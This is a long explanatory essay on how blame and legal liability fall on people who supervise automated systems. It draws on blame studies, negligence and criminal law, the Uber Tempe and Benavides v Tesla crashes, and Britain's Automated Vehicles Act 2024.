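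Five people are too few to show how common such judgements are, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. The managers were also partly right. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours, so this alert was much more suspicious than the average one. The operator may not have known that, but he could have called to ask. A call would have taken far less time than a 15-minute inspection, and the calculation doesn't include that option.

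### How observers blame drivers

Larger studies show that people often blame the supervisor more than the machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described fatal crashes to 786 Americans. In each story, a car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score out of 100.

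When the machine was driving and a supervising person swerved into a pedestrian for no reason, the person scored 87 for blame and the machine 16. When the person was driving and the supervising machine did the same, the machine scored 84 and the person 19. People were therefore not generally reluctant to blame machines.

But when the machine drove towards a pedestrian and the supervisor failed to step in, the supervisor scored 73 and the machine 57. The machine scored 68 for the same mistake when its supervisor was another machine. A second study found a larger effect. The car or its manufacturer scored 76 when a fully autonomous car hit the pedestrian and 60 when a person was supervising. The presence of a person who also fails seems to take some of the blame off the machine. This is how supervisors can become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system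 they had little control over.

Awad and colleagues could not explain the difference. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so they did not expect less of the machine. The difference also disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five. The scores of 73 and 57 add up to 130, so participants evidently weren't dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the drivers, and the scores can't be compared directly with ResQu. A supervisor who always lets the machine carry on would score 0 on ResQu, but these participants were judging a failure to act, which ResQu doesn't measure.

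In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people are more forgiving when they know why the supervisor failed. They recruited 250 people and kept 238. In every story, a partially automated car drove well for a long time, then asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or letting their mind wander before the request.

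Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to take over. But they did not hold these drivers less responsible, or the car or manufacturer more responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

Participants also held drivers whose minds had wandered about as responsible as those who had chosen to do something else. This counts somewhat against the view that most people would blame Tom more than Ruth. But each participant read only one story, so nobody compared a Tom with a Ruth, and the study could have missed a modest difference. Beckers and colleagues also asked how "responsible" each party was without saying which sense of the word they meant. Many participants gave reasons that fit role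 responsibility, such as that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what the manual required.

More than half of the participants had never driven a partially automated car, and the researchers did not tell them how hard it is to keep watching one. It would be useful to repeat the study with that information. If participants then blamed the driver less, their not knowing the research on attention would explain part of the gap between what people expect of drivers and what drivers can do.

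### Radiologists before mock juries

A radiologist who misses something on a scan may face a jury that knows an AI program found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned what an AI program had concluded.

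AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a trade report on a study of mock jurors, says they were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the program had found it. Telling the jurors how often the program made mistakes weakened this effect. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the program than when the two disagreed.

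These judgements fit ResQu better than the judgements of drivers do. A radiologist who overrules the program determines the result, and so contributes more than one who follows it. But the jurors may just have thought that a warning gave the radiologist a good reason to look again, which is sensible if the warnings are usually right. Suppose 10 in 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the program flags 9 of them along with 99 healthy scans. Only one flag in 12 is correct, so dismissing one may be reasonable. Jurors can't work this out unless somebody tells them the error rates.

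Hindsight probably contributes too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who writes that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained expert for missing it. An AI program that marks the abnormality makes it easier for the injured patient's lawyer to show it to jurors.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the case they considered, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the program had flagged in a patient with a suspected stroke, and a clot-dissolving drug then made the bleeding worse. Nearly 75 per cent of the jurors thought a radiologist who had read the scan once had failed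 in their duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for one who had read it twice.

The second reading changed neither the radiologist's conclusion nor the patient's injury, so it did not affect the radiologist's causal responsibility. The jurors were judging how careful the radiologist had been, which is what negligence is about. But a hospital could exploit this by requiring a quick second look that protects its doctors without catching more bleeds.

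Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. If doctors come to believe this, some may accept advice they think is wrong. That would lower both their ResQu scores and their legal risk, and make them less useful as a check on the program.

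### How supervisors judge themselves

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked supervisors how responsible they felt. The 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, so participants could choose from six, four, two or one, depending on their group. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

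Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. If all six actions are equally common overall, and participants choose each available action equally often, their ResQu scores would be 0 with one action, 0.39 with two, 0.77 with four and 1 with six. Felt responsibility did not rise in this way. Participants seem to have cared about whether they had a choice, and much less about how many actions they could choose from.

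Feeling responsible can be misleading. Participants who could choose between actions felt more responsible for the last drone crash than those who had only one available, even though no choice could have prevented it. Those with one action could still refuse it, but participants refused every available action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because refusing would not have saved the drone.

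The group with one action also made the best decisions, while limiting people to two actions instead of six did not clearly improve their decisions. So in this experiment, the AI system made the drone safer only when it left the supervisor with nothing to decide. The participants were not drone pilots, and no real drone could crash, so professionals might feel differently. But a designer could easily give supervisors a second, useless option to make them feel responsible, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

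### What a careful supervisor would have changed

To find out how much of a crash was Tom's doing, we need a measure that counts failures to act. In one model that Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the person's own action decided the outcome. Ruth could have prevented her crash by braking, with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and her score is 1. The van could also have prevented it by braking, so its score is 1 too. But Tom also scores 1, because the model doesn't include how likely he and Ruth each were to notice the lorry.

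It is more useful to compare what Tom did with what a careful driver would have done. If careful drivers in his position would miss the lorry 28 per cent of the time, the crash rate in the Volvo experiment, and drivers reading their phones would always miss it, then putting the phone away would prevent 72 of every 100 crashes involving a phone, and would probably have prevented Tom's. Ruth was already doing what a careful driver does, apart from a lapse she may not have been able to prevent, so by the same comparison little or none of her crash was due to carelessness.

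If careful drivers missed the lorry 90 per cent of the time, putting the phone away would prevent only 10 of those 100 crashes. Tom would be just as reckless, but his recklessness would explain much less of the harm. The harder a machine is to supervise, the less plausibly its maker can attribute a crash to the supervisor's carelessness.

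## How do courts treat a supervisor's lapse of attention?

A court would probably find Ruth negligent as well as Tom. She was trying to watch the road and may not have been able to prevent her lapse, but a reasonable driver brakes for a stationary lorry, and she braked too late. Courts have decided few cases about drivers whose minds wandered while a machine was driving, so this prediction rests on older cases about ordinary lapses. Those cases offer a supervisor little defence against an injured person's claim for compensation, though rather more against criminal prosecution.

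### The reasonable person

An English court set the standard of care in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Neighbours warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would "chance it". It did, and the fire destroyed Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not have to pay for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges disagreed, and Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's own judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The court held that Menlove owed his neighbours the care that a man of ordinary prudence would have taken.

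The rule can be harsh. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was on her third lesson. She had injured her instructor, who was sitting beside her to supervise. The court halved his damages because he had shared control of the car.

Judges consider the circumstances, so Ruth's lawyer could point out that she had been watching a nearly faultless machine for 40 minutes, and that 28 per cent of drivers in the Volvo experiment hit the obstacle. But the legal standard is the reasonable person, not the average person, so a court can call speeding negligent even though many drivers do it. Ruth would have to show that a driver taking proper care might also have missed the lorry. Many jurors would probably resist this argument, since people in the surveys of blame held drivers responsible even when their minds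 had wandered.

### Emergencies and sudden illness

Under the law, someone who faces a sudden emergency that she didn't cause need only act as a reasonable person would in that emergency. In *Cordas v Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi, and the driver braked and jumped out while it was still moving. The taxi injured a mother and her two children, but the court found the driver had not been negligent.

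A supervisor could use this argument if she steered the wrong way after her car swerved without warning. It would help Ruth less, because she made her mistake before she knew there was an emergency. The injured man could also say that a Level 2 driver is there to deal with sudden failures.

The law also excuses people incapacitated by an unforeseen illness. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because low blood sugar had impaired his driving. He didn't know he had the condition that caused it, and the Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent. Drivers who fall asleep usually get no such excuse. Connecticut's highest court reasoned in *Bushnell v Bushnell* (1925) that sleep normally comes with some warning, so the fault usually lies in the driver's earlier choice to ignore it and keep driving.

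Courts have not generally treated ordinary inattention as an incapacity. One practical reason is that doctors can confirm an illness, whereas anyone who has hit something can claim that their mind had wandered. Ruth still seems closer to the lorry driver than to the driver who fell asleep, because a wandering mind gives less warning than sleep and people often notice it only afterwards.

### The Learned Hand formula

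The best-known formula for negligence comes from a case about an absent supervisor. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

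In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

The war had made the harbour crowded and busy, so barges were quite likely to break loose. Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours, but didn't say one had to be there day and night.

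The formula clearly counts against Tom. Suppose reading his phone adds 1 in 100,000 to his chance of a serious crash, and such a crash does $5 million of harm on average. The expected harm is $50, and waiting until he has parked is a far smaller burden. It is harder to say what precaution Ruth failed to take, since she was already looking at the road.

### Why unavoidable lapses still count

In *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988), the legal scholar Mark Grady distinguished precautions that last, such as a guard on a saw, from those that people must keep repeating, such as looking at the road. Nobody repeats a precaution perfectly. Grady argued that courts consider the single precaution a person omitted and ignore how much effort perfect consistency would have taken.

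Suppose Ruth has to check the road 5,000 times during a shift. Each check takes a tenth of a cent's worth of effort and prevents one cent of expected harm. B is less than P × L for every check, so a court that considers any single check she missed will find her negligent. Suppose also that she misses five checks on an average shift, and that an extra break costing $10 would halve that number. The break would prevent only 2.5 cents of expected harm, so Hand's formula doesn't require it. Ruth is therefore negligent five times in an average shift, even though she takes as much care over the whole shift as the formula requires.

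Grady concluded that negligence law contains a pocket of strict liability, because courts hold people liable for lapses that even careful people occasionally have. He used this to explain why better medical technology had led to more malpractice claims. A dialysis machine saves patients who would otherwise die, but it also adds many checks that staff can forget. Automation can have the same effect on a driver, removing some of the work but adding the task of checking the machine.

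Courts have reasons to treat even an unavoidable lapse as negligence. They usually can't tell it from a careless one, an innocent person has been injured, and the driver's insurer will normally pay. The rule is therefore easier to defend as a way of deciding who pays than as a judgement about the driver, so a finding of negligence is poor evidence that a supervisor deserves blame.

### What a criminal conviction requires

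Criminal courts require a worse failure and stronger proof than civil courts do. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) quotes the definition of negligence in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. The person must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and the failure must be "a gross deviation from the standard of care" of a reasonable person. Recklessness usually requires that the person knew of the risk and took it anyway. Tom might have been reckless, but Ruth's few seconds of inattention would probably not amount even to criminal negligence.

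Inattention alone can justify a manslaughter conviction if it is serious enough. In *R v Adomako* (1994), a tube carrying oxygen to a patient came loose during an eye operation. An alarm sounded about four and a half minutes later, but the anaesthetist didn't find the loose tube, and the patient's heart stopped nine minutes after the tube came loose. One expert said a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld the anaesthetist's conviction for manslaughter.

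The supervisor had nine minutes to notice, about half of them after an alarm. The experiments on attention give us good reason to expect a careful person to miss something for several seconds, but little reason to expect a careful person to miss it for that long.

### Automation bias and war crimes

Trusting a machine too much can protect its supervisor from liability for the most serious crimes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile system mistook a British military aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and shot the aircraft down, killing both crew members. Coco asks whether they would have committed a war crime if the aircraft had been civilian.

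Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, an operator who attacks civilians because they believe a machine's report that the target is military probably can't be convicted of the crime of attacking civilians. The crime requires intent and knowledge, and this operator has neither, so the more completely an operator trusts the machine, the harder it is to convict them. The mistake can be unreasonable as long as it is honest, although a very unreasonable mistake may suggest that the operator is lying.

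Some lawyers have suggested treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover operators who suspect an error and avoid checking so that they can deny knowing. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Neither standard would cover an operator whose automation bias kept them from seeing any risk. Prosecuting the commander instead may not work, because on the usual view commanders answer for crimes that their human subordinates commit, and here the operator may have committed none.

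Coco proposes that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He hopes this would encourage operators to take more care, but acknowledges that the evidence on accountability is disputed. A negligence offence would also leave some deaths unpunished, because a reasonable person with one minute and no other source of information might well have trusted the machine too. Strict liability would allow convictions in those cases, even though the operators had done nothing wrong.

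### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the car and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

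| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software kept changing its classification, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognised the danger but delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
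| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Vasquez braked |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites a report that the Volvo system would have been expected to stop the car before it reached Herzberg.

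Vasquez was looking down for most of the last 6 seconds and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television programme on her own phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it.

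Uber originally put two people in each car, but cut this to one a few months before the crash. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety manager and no formal safety plan for its testing. The NTSB traced these weaknesses to an "inadequate safety culture" and listed them as contributing to the crash. It also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of the tests, and noted that Herzberg was probably impaired by drugs and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

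The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019 the prosecutor Sheila Polk, who had taken over the decision from another county because of a possible conflict of interest, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter did not explain why. She recommended that the police find out what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

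Vasquez's lawyers said that she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on another device. If so, she was more like Tom answering his dispatcher than Tom reading a private message, and her employer would share more of the blame. No jury decided between these accounts, because she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser charge. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

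A plea sets no precedent, and it leaves open whether a jury would have found a gross deviation from reasonable care. It also doesn't show how the law treats someone like Ruth, because Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking down. The clearest lesson is how differently the two inquiries were framed. The NTSB asked why an operator would stop watching, which led it to examine Uber's staffing and supervision, while the prosecutors had to identify a defendant who had committed a specific offence.

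### When inattention makes a product defective

An injured person who sues the maker may be able to use the supervisor's lapse of attention as part of the case. Carmakers can foresee that some drivers will stop watching the road, even though they do not intend it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended "or in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under the second, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

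Courts applied similar reasoning to factory machines long before cars could steer themselves. In *Bexiga v Havir* (1972), a punch press crushed a young worker's hand, and the maker argued that he had been careless. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that his carelessness was no defence, because a guard would have prevented this kind of accident and is meant to protect workers from such mistakes.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many American courts consult, says that users may be inattentive or unmotivated to follow instructions, and that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

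Hand's formula can also give a different result for the maker than for the driver. Suppose a camera that monitors the driver costs $100 per car and lowers the chance of a fatal crash over the car's life by 1 in 20,000, and such a crash does $10 million of harm. The camera then prevents $500 of expected harm per car. The maker has to install it only once, whereas the driver would have to prevent every lapse herself. Evidence like the NTSB's criticism of Ford's easily reset timer could help a claimant show that such a precaution was available.

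However, a product isn't defective just because its users make foreseeable mistakes. Drivers foreseeably speed, but the law doesn't require carmakers to sell cars that can't exceed the speed limit. The claimant has to show that a better design was reasonable and would have prevented or reduced the harm, and both questions were central to *Benavides v Tesla*.

### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph, but data from the car showed that he had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (CleanTechnica, 2025). He told police, "I dropped my phone, and looked down" (Michigan Public, *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025). The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her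 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

Fortune (2025) reports that Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued McGee separately and settled with him, which left Tesla as the only defendant at the trial. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car badly and given inadequate warnings.

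The plaintiffs argued that the design had three defects. Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, although Tesla could have used the car's location to prevent this (geofencing). It checked the driver's attention only through the steering wheel. And it neither warned McGee nor braked for the obstacle in front of him. According to a summary by Quimbee, a publisher of study aids for law students, a driver locked out for ignoring warnings could also turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then into drive.

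The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had taught drivers to trust the car too much. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. The owner's manual told drivers to pay attention, but the plaintiffs said the warnings were hard to find. Judge Bloom thought a jury could accept this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025).

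In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It said he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he had admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable car with all the features they wanted.

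The last point is weaker than it sounds. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a system that restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways and monitored the driver with a camera. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked Tesla and other carmakers to limit their systems to the roads they were designed for. So at least two of the three proposed features were available, though not yet common. Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made, which can include features that most makers have not yet adopted.

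Tesla's argument about causation is stronger. If McGee looked down for only a few seconds, a camera might not have warned him in time. At 62 mph the car would have travelled nearly 140 metres before a 5-second timer ran out. Automatic braking might not have helped while he was pressing the accelerator. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot off, but he might have reached for his phone anyway. The plaintiffs' best answer is that he reached for the phone because he trusted the car. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way. Most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment had expected the same. But McGee had an incentive to say so, since it moved some of the responsibility to Tesla.

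### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, and set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The other $86 million or so was attributed to McGee, but he was not on trial, and under Florida's rules the plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla.

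The jury evidently did not think that automation excused McGee, because it assigned him twice as much of the fault as it assigned Tesla. It also did not accept that his recklessness cleared Tesla. The percentages are a judgement about how to divide the fault, not a measurement of causal responsibility, and they don't show which alleged defects persuaded the jurors.

Judge Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals that covers Florida, arguing that irrelevant evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes and missing data turned the jury against it. On the missing data, Electrek, a trade site that is openly critical of Tesla on this case, reports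 that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

The Chamber of Commerce and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed briefs supporting Tesla, arguing that large awards discourage companies from developing safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an interest in the answer, and a single verdict is not evidence for either position.

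The appeal court could also uphold the finding of fault but reduce the award. The three states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would cut them to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. In the latest filing, in November 2026, Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The court had not yet ruled.

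### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish argues that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot switched off and left two fairly junior pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the wings stalled and lost lift. He needed to push the nose down, but the aircraft's warnings made this harder to work out. When the nose was far too high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the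 readings valid again and brought the warning back, as if the pilot had made a mistake. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

The French investigators described both technical and human causes. American news reports focused on the pilots, and one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

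Elish thinks the rules of aviation encourage this. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. When regulators certify an autopilot, they also assume it works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that assumption, if the pilot can't cope with the handover, only the pilot has failed. By contrast, in a 1986 article she discusses, an aviation expert praised a new Airbus as smart enough to protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

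To call someone a moral crumple zone, we need to show that they had less control than the blame implies. It isn't obvious that this was true of the pilots of Flight 447. More than a minute after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, and recovering from the stall should have been easy. Elish replies that years of monitoring had left the junior pilots with little practice, which would have reduced their real control even though the controls worked. Research on fading skills makes this plausible, but explaining why the pilots failed doesn't show that they were blameless.

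The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's idea. Within days, the police released video of Vasquez looking down, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although Uber had chosen the software, the delay in braking and the number of people in the car. But Vasquez had far more control than Elish's term suggests, because she could have watched the road. The NTSB's report also covered Uber's failings nearly as much as Vasquez's, which is the opposite of what Elish feared. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

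*Benavides* is a poor example of blame misattributed to a human supervisor. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, McGee, who had dropped his phone and looked down while speeding. It assigned the other third to Tesla, which received nearly all the publicity and, if the judgment survives, will pay far more than its share of the compensation.

Elish's counterexample may help explain the difference. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians who operated it. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident. The *Benavides* jury heard the case six years after the crash, with evidence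 that included Tesla's internal documents and the recovered data. Two cases can't prove that timing matters, especially as one was criminal and the other civil. Elish also wrote about public perceptions rather than legal liability, though she warned that perceptions could influence liability, for example if injured operators don't sue because they believe they were at fault.

### When the task was within the person's power

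Lawyers who file invented citations have a much weaker excuse than Ruth. Generative AI sometimes makes up court cases that look real, and a lawyer who uses it is supervising its output. In *Wadsworth v Walmart* (2025), a federal court in Wyoming found that eight of the nine cases in a filing did not exist. One lawyer had drafted the filing with AI, and the court fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues had signed it without reading it, and the court fined them $1,000 each. Later that year, in *Noland v Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false.

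A lawyer checking citations can look up every case at her own pace, and a false one will be missing from the database, so she doesn't need the vigilance it takes to notice a rare signal at an unpredictable moment. If a brief cites 20 cases and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes an hour. Lawyers who skip this check are therefore at fault under both Hand's formula and most theories of blame. The comparison would be less fair to a lawyer who looked up a real case but missed a subtle error in the AI's account of it, because her task is closer to that of the reviewers who missed silent defects in code.

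Signing a court filing also makes a lawyer's duty clear. American federal rules require the signer to make a reasonable inquiry first, so a lawyer can't pass this duty to a program or a junior colleague. The driver of a car with Level 2 automation has an equally clear duty to watch the road, but it is much harder to perform.

A driver who overrides the automation is also in a different position from one who fails to notice that it has gone wrong. In July 2026 NTSB investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced Level 2 system, in a fatal crash in Texas (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). If the driver took control on purpose, limits on human vigilance do not excuse what happened next. But a driver can also override a system by pressing the wrong pedal, and a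 jury found Tesla partly at fault even though McGee had a foot on the accelerator. A court would need to know why the driver intervened, what the car was doing at the time, and whether its design made a mistaken override more likely.

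## Which laws and safety rules allow for human limits?

Courts judge a supervisor after the accident, mostly by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Lawmakers and safety regulators can act before a van like Ruth's goes on sale. They can decide how attentive its driver must be, how long she gets to respond, and what the van must do if she doesn't. Each decision depends on an assumption about what people can do, so we can compare the rules by those assumptions and by what happens when a person falls short of them.

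### Britain's line between watching and not watching

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only because its driver is watching does not qualify.

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, the official bodies that review the law, proposed this line because of research on attention. Their summary report discusses the "problem of passivity", which is that people find it harder to monitor a task than to do it. Once they stop watching the road and thinking about it, they can do little about sudden events. The Commissions concluded that users "should not be held accountable for failing to notice problems".

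The Act does this by creating a new legal role, the user-in-charge, who sits in an authorised vehicle, in a position to control it, while it drives itself. Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use*, she commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light or hits a lorry, a court can't convict her of careless or dangerous driving.

A driver can keep her immunity after the car hands back control. Suppose the car steers towards a barrier and hands over half a second before the impact. She is in control when it crashes, but the crash results from what the car did earlier. She keeps her immunity unless the crash also results from her own driving after the handover, and that driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could use the phrase "in the circumstances" to allow for the unsteady steering that drivers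 show just after a takeover, although the Act doesn't mention it.

If a vehicle doesn't need anyone on board to be in charge, a licensed operator must take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. This puts the duty on an organisation, which can add staff or take vehicles off the road, rather than on the remote worker who happened to answer.

### What the user-in-charge must still do

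The user-in-charge may stop watching, but she can't stop being available. The car may issue a transition demand, which tells her to take control by the end of a set period. The government must make rules to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough for her to prepare to take control and then take it
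- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car alerts her again when the period ends, and deals safely with the situation if she hasn't responded.

Her immunity ends with the transition period. But if she doesn't respond and the car fails to deal with that safely, she is immune for the resulting offence. The Act therefore allows for someone who responds too slowly, provided the car was supposed to cope without her.

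The result could be less clear if the car stops in a motorway lane and another driver hits it. Her immunity might then depend on whether stopping there was a safe way to handle her failure to respond.

She would also need evidence, because anyone who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. If one had expired and she blamed the car for what happened next, she would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution would then have to disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. She would struggle to meet either burden without the car's own records.

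The Act does not set a length for the transition period. The Department for Transport asked whether there should be a minimum, and whether the period should vary with the person or the situation, in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026. It also asked for evidence on how safely drivers resume control. "Long enough for the user-in-charge" could mean long enough for a typical driver or for nearly everyone, and measured takeover times vary so much that these two readings would require very different periods.

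The remaining duties mostly concern things people can control. According to the Department, a user-in-charge must hold a licence, stay sober, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. She may take her eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a demand, but she may not use a phone. The phone ban fits the finding that holding a device slows a takeover much more than doing a hands-free task does.

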